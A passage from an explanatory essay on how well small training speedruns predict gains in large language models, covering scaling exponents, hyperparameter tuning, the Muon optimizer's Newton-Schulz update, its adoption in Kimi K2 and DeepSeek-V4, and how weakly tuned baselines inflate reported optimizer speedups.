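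Many large models have mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few of many separate sub-networks, called experts. If the router picks 8 of 384 experts for each token, an average expert receives about 2 percent of the tokens in a batch, so its gradients are much noisier than those of an ordinary layer. The speedrun's model has no experts, so its results can't show how well an optimizer works with such noisy gradients.

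### Whether ideas change the exponent

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that *g* hardly changes with the recipe, because the exponents come from general features of language models and new ideas change only the coefficients. In their account, the loss above *E* has three parts. One is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, because of the function that turns a model's output scores into probabilities. The other two are inversely proportional to the model's width and to its depth. For a model with the best ratio of width to depth, this makes *a* and *b* both 1/3 and *g* 1/6. Each idea's speedup would then be (*k*/*k′*)^6 at every scale, so a 3 percent cut in *k* would give a speedup of 1.20.

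Liu and Gore fit this law to three families of models, and it agrees well with the data. They also cite evidence that Muon gives a constant-factor speedup over Adam. However, they fixed the exponents before fitting most of these curves. When they let the time exponent vary for four models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. They consider this consistent with 1/3, but exponents in that range would put *g* anywhere from about 0.161 to 0.175, a spread nearly five times the 0.003 difference that reversed the gain in the example. They point out that early training seems to follow a shallower curve, with data exponents of about 0.14 to 0.19. If so, a short speedrun may test a trick partly in an early phase that a production run soon passes.

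Results from simpler models suggest that a gain can instead grow with scale. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) compared optimizers in random-feature regression, a simplified setting that theorists use to study scaling. On data with statistics similar to those of natural language, the scaling exponent was about 0.12 for ordinary gradient descent and about 0.31 for the natural gradient, a more elaborate method. A difference that large would make the better optimizer's speedup grow enormously with model size. Ramani and Jain leave open whether large language models behave similarly, and they mention recent evidence that the advantage of such optimizers may shrink with scale.

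Researchers can rarely measure exponents precisely enough to tell how a gain will change with scale. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate law for each of five optimizers, using more than 250 training runs on models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The fits were unstable. When runs were left out one at a time, AdamW's *b* of 0.38 varied with a standard deviation of 0.04, which by itself moves *g* by about 0.013. The fitted irreducible loss, *E*, ranged from 1.80 to 2.11 across optimizers, although it should depend only on the text. Very different fitted values can produce nearly the same curve over the tested range but different predictions beyond it.

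Volkova and colleagues therefore take the exponents from AdamW and give every other optimizer only two numbers of its own, *ρN* and *ρD*. The optimizer then behaves as if the model were *ρN* times as large and the data *ρD* times as plentiful. In the compute-optimal form, its speedup is *ρN* · *ρD* at every scale. They report that this law is much more stable and extrapolates better. But the law assumes a constant speedup, so a good fit over a thirtyfold range of model sizes is only weak evidence that the speedup stays constant over the much larger range above it.

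### Small models need more tuning

Lourie and colleagues found that too little hyperparameter search can hide a scaling law. They trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with randomly drawn values for seven hyperparameters, including learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They then fitted a scaling law to the best results for models up to 34 million parameters and tested it on the larger ones. With 4 configurations per model size, no law was visible. With 16 it was still too noisy to estimate, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Other choices, such as whether to count the embeddings as parameters, mattered much less.

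The reason is that good settings are rarer in small models. They make up 7.9 percent of random draws at 4 million parameters and 28.1 percent at 134 million, so someone who tries four settings has a 28 percent chance of finding at least one good one for the smaller model and a 73 percent chance for the larger. These odds assume a loose definition of "good", which is within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. At roughly four characters per token, that is nearly 0.3 in the units of the speedrun's validation loss, where contestants compete over differences of thousandths.

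Light tuning can therefore make a gain seem to grow or shrink with scale when it does neither. Suppose two recipes are equally good at every size when well tuned, but one is more sensitive to its settings. After a quick search at each size, the sensitive recipe will probably look worse in the smallest models and catch up as they grow, so it will falsely seem to scale better. If the baseline is the sensitive recipe, the new idea will seem to help small models a lot and larger ones less.

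Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found the same weakness in comparisons of training data. At 125 million parameters, almost exactly the speedrun's size, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of a dataset. When they ranked 23 datasets with the small model at a commonly used learning rate, the ranking disagreed badly with that of a tuned billion-parameter model. With a learning rate at least 30 times lower, the rank correlation between the two sizes rose above 0.95. Lowering the learning rate therefore let the small model closely predict the larger one's ranking of datasets, but it wouldn't help anyone choose an optimizer.

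Both studies suggest that small runs are misleading mainly when researchers tune them too little. A speedrun's current record is well tuned, but it covers only one model size, and a comparison at one size can't distinguish a change in *k* from a change in *g*.

The two designs in Lourie and colleagues' normalization test differed in this kind of sensitivity. One normalizes before each layer's main computation, and the other normalizes after it. They tried about 500 configurations of the normalize-after design at both 4 million and 34 million parameters, while 128 at each size were enough for the normalize-before design. As the models grew, the normalize-before results clustered near the best achievable loss, while many normalize-after runs stayed at a worse value.

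When the fitted curves were extended, normalization after eventually won only if each design had its own irreducible loss, *E*. If the two shared one, normalization before stayed ahead. Far from the data, comparing two scaling laws amounts to comparing two estimates of *E*, and small models provide very little information about *E*. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs per size from the same experiment, the curves agreed near the data but their estimates of *E* varied widely. They advise against choosing a recipe just because it has the lowest extrapolated loss. König and colleagues go further and treat saying that a scaling law exists as already claiming that small-run results extend to large runs.

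### Which past innovations gained with scale

Gundlach and colleagues asked which innovations of the past decade gave speedups that grew with compute, because two estimates of algorithmic progress disagreed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of past models, had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed, they could account for less than a factor of 10.

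They then compared a modern transformer with two other designs at a range of sizes. One was a "retro" transformer with older forms of the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning rate schedule. The other was an LSTM, the kind of network that language models used before transformers. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at 11 widths in short runs and used the results to set the learning rate for every full run. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results above 10^16 FLOP.

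The exponent *g* was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. The retro transformer's *g* was 0.089, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as practically equal to the modern transformer's. They also found little difference in slope between Adam and SGD.

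The other innovation whose gain grew with scale was a better way to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan's 2020 scaling law led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on. DeepMind corrected this in 2022 with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed an earlier 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, rather than measured, how much compute is wasted by following Kaplan's law, assuming that the Chinchilla law is correct. Their formula gives a speedup of only about 1.07 times at 10^18 FLOP, 1.8 at 10^21 and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, which they take as typical of 2023. At Kimi K2's 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it would be about 28. A speedrun could hardly have detected this improvement, even though it became one of the most valuable in the field.

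At the 2023 level of compute, switching from the LSTM to a transformer that followed Kaplan's advice made training 352 times more efficient. The Chinchilla correction contributed a further factor of 3.7 and everything else about 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, the first two innovations, whose gains grew with scale, account for 88 percent of the total. The transformer accounts for 72 percent, compared with about 20 percent in the 2024 study.

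Most speedrun tricks change a component or an optimizer, as do the innovations that make up the 2.6. This evidence suggests that each trick would give a modest speedup that stays roughly constant with scale. Their combined speedup would also be smaller than the product of their individual speedups. In small models, all the changes from the LSTM to the modern transformer gave a joint speedup of 7.9, while multiplying the individual speedups predicts 21.7. But "constant" is an approximation. If the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, the modern components' speedup would nearly double between a speedrun and Kimi K2.

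The main objection to these results is how far they extrapolate. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for the LSTM, while the conclusions reached as far as 10^23. It also warns against relying too much on one paper. The paper's own sensitivity analysis supports the objection. Changing the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP, moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The two innovations whose gains grew with scale still account for most of the progress in each case, so that conclusion is less sensitive to this assumption than the total is.

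Critics also question which innovations belong in the group with constant gains. Gundlach and colleagues took a fixed speedup of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers from the literature. Forethought cites two later estimates, 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. The estimates differ too much to establish the size of the gain, but they make a constant factor of 2 unlikely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, broadly accepts the account of scale dependence but argues that Gundlach and colleagues' paper leaves out some tricks, as well as methods for handling long texts and everything after mid-2023.

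Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that limited tuning is another weakness of their study. They searched only over the learning rate and took most other settings from earlier work, though their models fall in the size range where Lourie and colleagues needed hundreds of random configurations to see an accurate scaling law. A targeted search is more efficient than random draws, and their transformer exponent agrees with an independent study's range of 0.092 to 0.106. Their LSTM result has no similar check because few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale, and better settings might narrow the gap between the LSTM and the transformer.

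## Muon, from a speedrun to trillion-parameter models

Muon has gone further than any other idea from the speedruns. Jordan first used it in a NanoGPT record in October 2024. Nine months later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with Muon. In 2026, DeepSeek used Muon for a model of 1.6 trillion parameters. The core calculation hardly changed, but Moonshot had to add several things around it that the speedrun hadn't needed.

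### How Muon computes an update

AdamW gives each number in a weight matrix its own step size, while Muon updates the matrix as a whole. Multiplying by a matrix stretches the input by different factors in different directions, and these factors are the matrix's singular values. In AdamW's updates, a few singular values are usually much larger than the rest, so each step changes the layer mainly along a few directions. Muon makes the singular values of its update roughly equal, so the weaker directions get steps about as large as the dominant ones. A matrix whose singular values all equal 1 is orthogonal (or semi-orthogonal if it isn't square), hence the "orthogonalized" in Muon's full name, "momentum orthogonalized by Newton-Schulz".

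For a weight matrix *W* with gradient *G*, one step goes as follows.

1. Muon updates the momentum, a running sum of past gradients: *M* ← 0.95*M* + *G*. It then gives the newest gradient extra weight by computing *N* = 0.95*M* + *G*.
2. It divides *N* by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to get *X*. This sum also equals the sum of the squared singular values, so no singular value of *X* can exceed 1.
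3. Five times over, it replaces *X* with *aX* + *b*(*XX*ᵀ)*X* + *c*(*XX*ᵀ)²*X*, where *a* = 3.4445, *b* = −4.7750 and *c* = 2.0315. This is the Newton-Schulz iteration.
4. It changes the weights: *W* ← *W* − *η* · *s* · *X*, where *η* is the learning rate and *s* is a factor that depends on the matrix's shape.

Computing singular values exactly is slow on a GPU. The third step gets around this because it consists only of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very fast. To see why it works, write *X* as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* only rotate or reflect and Σ contains the singular values. Then (*XX*ᵀ)*X* is *U*Σ³*V*ᵀ and (*XX*ᵀ)²*X* is *U*Σ⁵*V*ᵀ. The directions stay as they were, and each singular value *x* becomes

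*f*(*x*) = 3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵

For a matrix with singular values 0.8 and 0.01, the first iteration changes 0.8 to 2.7556 − 2.4448 + 0.6657 = 0.9765. It multiplies 0.01 by about 3.44, because the second and third terms are negligible for such a small value.

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.800 | 0.976 | 0.721 | 1.089 | 0.696 | 1.119 |
| Small | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.118 | 0.400 | 1.093 | 0.699 |

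The ratio between the two values falls from 80 to 1.6. Neither value can settle at 1 with these coefficients, because *f*(1) is 0.701. lucaslingle's *AdamW or Muon?* reports that the results generally fall between 0.7 and 1.3. Jordan accepted this imprecision to save iterations. According to a comment in his code, which the software package NequIP copies unchanged, he chose the coefficients to make the curve as steep as possible at zero, where small singular values need the most enlargement. Five iterations can enlarge a tiny value by a factor of at most about 485, so a singular value of 0.0001 still ends below 0.05.

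It is unclear how much precision matters. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), Moonshot's report on its first tests of Muon, found that ten iterations gave a more accurate result than five but no better model. *What's Muon?*, an essay on choosing the coefficients, argues that steepness matters more early in training and precision more in long runs. DeepSeek uses ten iterations, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The first eight use Jordan's coefficients, and the last two use 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1 and so leave a singular value of 1 unchanged. These last two iterations would bring values of 0.70 and 1.12 to within 0.001 of 1.

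Muon only works on matrices, so AdamW still updates scalar and vector parameters, such as biases and normalization weights. By convention, AdamW also updates the token embeddings and output layer, although these are matrices. The embeddings and output layer make up a far smaller share of a large model than of a small one, so Muon trains nearly all of Kimi K2's weights but a much smaller share of the speedrun model's. Some architectures need further exceptions. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), a study of pretraining optimizers, got better results by using AdamW for the convolution weights in Mamba layers, an alternative to attention.

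### Ancestors and first records

The documentation for the Optax software library describes Muon as a variant of Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018. Shampoo accumulates two matrices from the gradient *G*, *L* from *GG*ᵀ and *R* from *G*ᵀ*G*, and uses *L*^(−1/4) · *G* · *R*^(−1/4) as its update. If it used only the current gradient, each singular value *x* of *G* would become *x*^(−1/2) · *x* · *x*^(−1/2) = 1. Muon approximates this result, but starts from the momentum instead of the current gradient.

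Another line of work derives the same update by looking for the change in *W* that lowers the loss fastest, under a limit on how much the change can stretch any input. That limit is on the change's largest singular value, or spectral norm. The best change reaches the limit in every direction, so all its singular values are equal. *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* extends this idea into a general theory of how to update each type of layer, and includes fast Newton-Schulz methods that Muon uses.

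Jordan first tried Muon on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. It cut the record for reaching 94 percent accuracy from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100 GPU, according to PyPI's *Muon optimizer* page. The page also lists a 1.35-times speedup in the NanoGPT speedrun, somewhat more than the 1.26 calculated from the record times before and after Muon. Jordan claims in a GitHub repository that Muon is over 30 percent more efficient per training example and takes less than 3 percent extra time.

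### Weight decay and the size of updates

Liu and colleagues at Moonshot took up three questions Jordan had left open: whether Muon would work for billions of parameters and trillions of tokens, how to run it on many GPUs, and whether it suits finetuning as well as pretraining. They first found that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more tokens. The weights and layer outputs kept growing until they exceeded the range in which the 16-bit numbers used in training are precise.

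Jordan's original code had no weight decay, and adding it solved this problem. The update becomes

*W* ← *W* − *η*(*s* · *X* + *λ* · *W*)

Muon's steps stay nearly the same size however small the gradient gets, so without the last term nothing stops the weights from growing. That term shrinks the weights more as they grow, until the shrinkage balances the rest of the update. If the singular values of *X* are about 1, those of *W* can't grow beyond roughly *s*/*λ*.

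Liu and colleagues at Moonshot compared AdamW, Muon, and Muon with weight decay on an 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, about five times the compute-optimal amount. Muon without weight decay learned fastest at first, but Muon with weight decay reached the lowest loss. In the NanoGPT speedrun, ordinary weight decay did more harm than good because the run ends before large weights become a problem, so the record-setting version left out a component that longer training needs. If Moonshot had tested only that version, it might reasonably have concluded that Muon helps only small models.

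The second change concerns the size of the updates. An orthogonalized matrix with *A* rows and *B* columns has min(*A*, *B*) singular values equal to 1, so its squared entries add up to min(*A*, *B*) and average 1/max(*A*, *B*). A typical entry therefore has a size of 1/√max(*A*, *B*), which is 0.036 for a square matrix of width 768, as in the speedrun, and 0.012 for one of width 7,168, as in Kimi K2. The entries of AdamW's updates typically have a size of 0.2 to 0.4, whatever the matrix's shape. Jordan's factor *s* = √max(1, *A*/*B*) adjusts for differences in shape between matrices in one model, at least when they have the same number of columns, but not for a change in the width of the whole model.

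Liu and colleagues use *s* = 0.2 · √max(*A*, *B*), which gives every matrix an update of about 0.2. To test the correction for shape, they trained an 800-million-parameter model with unusually wide layers for 4 billion tokens. The validation loss was 2.812 with a single factor for all matrices and 2.789 with the correction. The larger practical benefit is that developers can reuse the learning rate and weight decay they have already tuned for AdamW. PyTorch now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's factor, which is the default, and Moonshot's.

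### Running Muon on thousands of GPUs

Large training runs save memory by dividing the optimizer state among the GPUs. This is easy with AdamW because each GPU can update its own slice of a matrix without the rest. But Muon's Newton-Schulz step needs the whole matrix. In Moonshot's distributed version, each GPU collects the missing pieces, computes the full update, and keeps only its own slice. Liu and colleagues report that this takes 1 to 1.25 times as much communication as AdamW. Muon's optimizer state takes less memory, since it stores one running average per weight instead of AdamW's two.

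Muon's five iterations add little arithmetic if no GPU repeats another's work. For a matrix whose shorter side is *m*, they take at most 5*m*/*B* times as much arithmetic as running a batch of *B* tokens forward and backward through the matrix. For a model like the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, with batches of 16 million tokens, that is about 0.5 percent. In Kimi K2, an average expert gets only 1.4 million of the 67 million tokens in a batch, but the shorter side of its matrices is 2,048, so the overhead is still about 0.7 percent.

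*Dion* (2025), which proposes a rival optimizer, objects that real systems do repeat the work, because several GPUs hold pieces of the same matrix and each computes the update for all of it. It estimates that Muon would be limited by computation in a run like Llama 3's even if communication took no time. Measurements of the optimizer's running time vary a lot. Liu and colleagues report that it usually takes 1 to 3 percent as long as the model's own computation, while *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which describes a faster way to do the iteration, reports 2 to 17 percent of total training time, depending on the batch size, the number of GPUs and how they divide the work. At 17 percent, a 1.35-fold reduction in tokens would make training only about 1.12 times faster.

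DeepSeek reduced the duplication by assigning each GPU whole matrices instead of slices of them. For the layers that every token uses, a packing algorithm gives each GPU at most five matrices and roughly the same amount of work. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that uneven packing adds less than 10 percent to memory use. A large developer can therefore keep Muon's overhead low, but only by rewriting part of its training system.

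### The claim of half the compute

To measure the speedup, Liu and colleagues trained five pairs of models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 9 to 39 billion tokens. They searched for the best AdamW settings and gave Muon the same ones, so any bias from tuning should have favoured AdamW. The fitted curves were

AdamW: *L* = 2.608 · *C*^(−0.054)

Muon: *L* = 2.506 · *C*^(−0.052)

From these they conclude that Muon needs about 52 percent of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, a speedup of 1.9.

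Muon's exponent is slightly smaller, which implies that its speedup shrinks with scale. Setting the two losses equal gives a speedup of about 2.09 · *C*^(−0.037). If *C* is in petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10^19 FLOP), a unit that makes the formulas give realistic losses, the speedup falls from 2.2 for the smallest pair to 2.0 for the largest, and extending the curves to Kimi K2's compute gives about 1.4. This last prediction is very weak, since the exponents have only three decimal places and rounding alone would allow anything from 1.2 to 1.7. Still, the "half the compute" figure describes models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the same data give no reason to expect it at a trillion. Independent groups have since measured smaller speedups, even at sizes within Moonshot's range.

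Moonshot also trained a larger pair of models. Moonlight has 16 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight-A had the same design and data but used AdamW, and Liu and colleagues compared the two after 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Test | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 45.3 | 43.2 |
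| HumanEval (short programs) | 29.3 | 37.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.1 | 19.8 |

Muon did better on most tests, especially in programming and mathematics, and worse on BBH. Training each model took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 16,000 times the speedrun's compute, which makes this pair much stronger evidence of transfer than the smaller ones. But it is a single comparison, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the eight-point gap there is 13 problems. Moonshot also compared the models before their learning rates had decayed, when the ranking of two optimizers can still change.

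Muon's advantage depended on using it from the start. Liu and colleagues finetuned a Muon-pretrained model and an AdamW-pretrained model with each optimizer, and the model that used Muon in both stages did best. Finetuning the AdamW-pretrained model with Muon brought no clear benefit. On Qwen2.5-7B, a public model from Alibaba, Muon finetuning scored slightly below Adam on all four tests, including GSM8K, where Muon scored 85.8 and Adam 89.8. A developer whose models were pretrained with AdamW therefore gains little by switching to Muon until it pretrains a new one.

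### Attention scores in Kimi K2

Moonshot's next problem, extremely large attention scores, appeared only in larger models. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying a query vector from one with a key vector from the other, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the scores become huge, nearly all the weight goes to one token, and training can become unstable. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that in a test run with plain Muon on a model of 53 billion parameters (9 billion active), the largest scores quickly passed 1,000. Moonshot saw this much less often with AdamW.

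As a possible cause, the report proposes that Muon's updates are more likely than Adam's to line up with directions in which the weights are already large, and so make those weights larger, because Muon's updates are equally strong in all directions while Adam's are strong in only a few. Attention multiplies the query and key matrices together, which compounds the growth in both.

Two standard remedies didn't suit Kimi K2. Softcapping limits the attention scores only after the model has computed them, so the underlying query-key products can still grow. Normalizing the queries and keys would limit the scores, but it requires the full keys, which Kimi K2's memory-saving form of attention never builds when the finished model is running.

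Moonshot instead devised QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights. After each optimizer step, it takes the largest score *S* that each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) produced on the batch. If *S* is above a threshold of 100, it computes *γ* = 100/*S* and multiplies both the query weights and the key weights of that head by √*γ*. If the largest score is 400, *γ* is 0.25 and both sets of weights are halved, so the same inputs would give a score of 100. In Kimi K2's form of attention, the heads share the part of the key that encodes position. QK-Clip leaves the weights for that part unchanged and multiplies the weights for the matching part of the head's query by *γ*.

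Moonshot tested whether clipping did any damage by training two 3-billion-parameter models, one with a much stricter threshold of 30, and found almost no difference in loss. In Kimi K2 itself, 12.7 percent of heads exceeded the threshold at least once in the first 70,000 steps, about 30 percent of training. After that, the scores fell on their own and QK-Clip stopped activating. Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens with no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in loss that can ruin a run.

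The speedrun could hardly have revealed this problem, both because its model is small and because contestants began normalizing queries and keys ten days after the first Muon record. They made every later improvement to Muon in a model with that protection. *DeepSeek-V4* supports this explanation because its attention layers also normalize queries and keys, and DeepSeek found that it did not need QK-Clip. Muon's stability therefore depends partly on the model's architecture, and moving an optimizer to a different architecture may remove a safeguard without anyone noticing.

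### Which production models use Muon

The table lists models whose developers describe their use of Muon in detail. The last column compares each model's training compute with the speedrun's 10^18 FLOP.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Largest batch, in tokens | Multiple of speedrun compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight, 2025 | 16 billion (3 billion) | 5.7 trillion | 34 million | 100,000 |
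| Kimi K2, 2025 | 1.04 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 67 million | 3 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 2026 | 284 billion (13 billion) | 32 trillion | 75.5 million | 2.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 94.4 million | 10 million |

The Chinese developer Z.ai also used Muon for GLM-4.5 in 2025 and later for GLM-5, according to NVIDIA. All the models in the table have mixture-of-experts layers, so the noisy gradients of rarely used experts evidently did not prevent successful training with Muon.

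DeepSeek kept most of Moonshot's recipe, including the weight decay of 0.1 and an update size of 0.18, close to Moonshot's 0.2. It says it chose Muon for faster convergence and better stability. Its training was less smooth than Kimi K2's, with repeated loss spikes that DeepSeek traced to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which token routing seemed to make worse. DeepSeek limited the values in those layers and, whenever a spike occurred, temporarily chose experts using slightly older weights. *DeepSeek-V4* does not attribute the spikes to Muon, and without an AdamW run for comparison, nobody can tell whether the optimizer made them more or less likely.

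Many well-known models used AdamW. Liu and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek's V2-Lite among them, and list Qwen2.5's optimizer as unknown. Both AdamW models date from 2024, before anyone had shown that Muon worked in large models, so they don't count as rejections of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't disclose the optimizers behind their main models, which may be AdamW, Muon or something better. The public record of adoption therefore comes mostly from Chinese companies that publish their models' weights.

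### How much weight adoption carries

Moonshot used Muon for a trillion-parameter run only after making its own comparisons at smaller sizes, and it had to invent QK-Clip in the process. DeepSeek's choice is perhaps stronger evidence for Muon, since DeepSeek had no stake in a competitor's optimizer, already had a working system built for AdamW, and had to redesign part of its software to switch. Both companies evidently judged that the benefit outweighed the extra work.

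However, DeepSeek's decision to adopt Muon was partly a result of Moonshot's, because DeepSeek built on Moonshot's published recipe. We also can't infer Muon's contribution from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's better test scores, because the model also has more than twice as many parameters as its predecessor, a new form of attention and different training data.

Nobody has trained the same trillion-parameter model twice, once with Muon and once with AdamW. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* reports some of the largest direct comparisons, on models of 30 and 72 billion parameters trained with about 5 × 10^22 FLOP each. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the usual batch size and kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW did not. This may matter a good deal to companies that train with tens of millions of tokens per batch, but it counts for little in a speedrun on eight GPUs. Kimi K2 used about 60 times as much compute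 as either of those models, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about 190 times as much. The evidence shows that Muon works at that scale, but the size of its speedup over AdamW there is still an extrapolation.

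## Controlled comparisons of optimizers across model sizes

Researchers measure how an optimizer's speedup changes with scale by training models of several sizes with each optimizer. Two careful sets of experiments disagree about whether the speedup of Muon and its relatives over AdamW shrinks as models grow. Wen and colleagues found that it falls from about 1.4 in models of 130 million parameters to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a steady 1.4 over nearly the same range. Muon would save more than a quarter of the compute for a production model if the speedup stayed at 1.4, but none if the decline continued.

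### A speedup that shrinks

Wen and colleagues compared 11 optimizers on 32-layer models that differed only in width, with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Their shortest runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that the Chinchilla study found best for a fixed amount of compute. Most of their longest runs used eight times as many tokens per parameter. Four of the optimizers (Muon, Scion, Kron and SOAP) are matrix-based, meaning they transform each gradient matrix as a whole. SOAP, a descendant of Shampoo, rotates the gradient into new coordinates and does Adam's calculation there. The other seven, including AdamW, scale each entry of the gradient separately.

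The researchers tuned the hyperparameters in three stages. First, for each optimizer and six combinations of model size and training length, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. Next, they identified the hyperparameters whose best values shifted with scale and retuned only those in six more combinations. AdamW had four of these (learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size), while Muon had only the learning rate. Finally, because a full search for every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, they predicted the best values at that size from a formula fitted to the 12 smaller cases. They checked the formula against a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

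The speedups were calculated by fitting a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size and estimating how many tokens AdamW would need to match each of the other optimizers. No optimizer exceeded a speedup of 1.4. The matrix-based ones reached about 1.3 in models of up to 520 million parameters, and their advantage grew with longer training but shrank with model size. Muon was best in shorter runs, while SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's speedup over AdamW was only about 1.1, and it was hardly faster than NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW. After 193 billion tokens at this size, the Muon model's lower loss brought no visible benefit on ten standard tests, where it averaged 66.98 and the AdamW model 67.15.

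Wen and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to 16 runs, which predict a slightly higher loss for Muon than for AdamW at 7 billion parameters. This is weak evidence, because small errors in a fitted curve grow quickly beyond the range of the data. The measured decline in Muon's advantage up to 1.2 billion parameters is more reliable, although it depends on whether Muon's predicted settings were as good as AdamW's.

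### How a weak baseline produces a false speedup

Wen and colleagues list ten optimizers whose inventors reported speedups over AdamW, eight of them twofold. SOAP's inventors were among the few who tuned the AdamW baseline separately. They reported a 1.4-fold speedup, the closest of all the claims to the retest result.

The speedrun's optimizer track shows how much settings alone can matter. *Leaderboard*, a log for AI agents working on the track, lists the starting baselines of 26 April 2026. AdamW needed 5,625 steps and Muon needed 3,600, or 3,500 with the learning rate and weight decay each raised by 25%. Further tuning reduced Muon's count to 3,325. In June 2026, a contestant reduced it to 3,250 with better settings and no change to the algorithm.

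Suppose a researcher had started from the 3,600-step baseline with an idea that does nothing at all.

1. The researcher adds the idea to Muon. Nobody knows which settings suit it, so a search seems only fair.
2. The researcher tries many learning rates, weight decays and schedules with the idea switched on. Since the idea does nothing, this amounts to tuning plain Muon.
3. The best run takes 3,250 steps.
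4. The researcher compares it with the published 3,600 and reports a speedup of 3,600/3,250, or 1.11.

In general,

reported speedup = true speedup × (baseline's steps as run / baseline's best steps) ÷ (new recipe's steps as run / new recipe's best steps)

In the example, the true speedup is 1, so the first ratio, 1.11, is too high and the second, 1, is correct. Equal tuning effort helps only if it leaves both recipes equally close to their best.

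An idea can also help only because it effectively changes a setting. If the baseline's learning rate is too low, any modification that enlarges the updates will help, whatever theory inspired it, and raising the learning rate would have the same effect.

The June retuning of Muon saved 75 steps, or 2.3 percent. That was more than the 60-step gap between the best agent and human entries in May, and as much as NorMuon, a variant that also evens out the size of Muon's updates across neurons, had appeared to save over tuned Muon. Plain Muon with better settings can therefore match the saving attributed to NorMuon in the comparison with the old baseline. NorMuon might also improve with retuning, so the result does not show that it is useless.

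Contestants have little reason to spend weeks improving AdamW, a baseline they don't expect to set a record. It takes 5,625 steps, 1.73 times Muon's 3,250, a much larger gap than Wen and colleagues found at about the same model size after tuning both optimizers. The track's fixed batch size may also explain part of the gap, but either way, 1.73 is not a reliable estimate of Muon's speedup at 124 million parameters.

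A highly tuned baseline can cause the opposite error. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026), which proposes another Muon variant, notes that contestants optimized the later speedrun records around the original Muon. Substituting a new optimizer into one of these records and retuning only its learning rate leaves the other settings tuned for Muon. The paper therefore relies mainly on the fourth record, set shortly after Muon was introduced.

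Less prominent hyperparameters also matter. In one of Wen and colleagues' searches, AdamW's loss fell from 3.298 to 3.263 after they doubled the warmup, halved the batch size and loosened the limit on gradient size, while keeping the learning rate the same. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2 percent change in loss can correspond to a 40 percent change in compute. By that estimate, the three adjustments were equivalent to a compute saving of about 20 percent, as large as the saving from many published optimizers.

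Sophia's inventors claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW for their optimizer, which estimates the curvature of the loss in each direction. They had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their program did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with shuffled data. When Wen and colleagues shuffled the data fully, Sophia had no significant advantage in models below 500 million parameters. A comparison can therefore mislead even when the baseline is well tuned, if another part of the setup worsens the baseline's performance.

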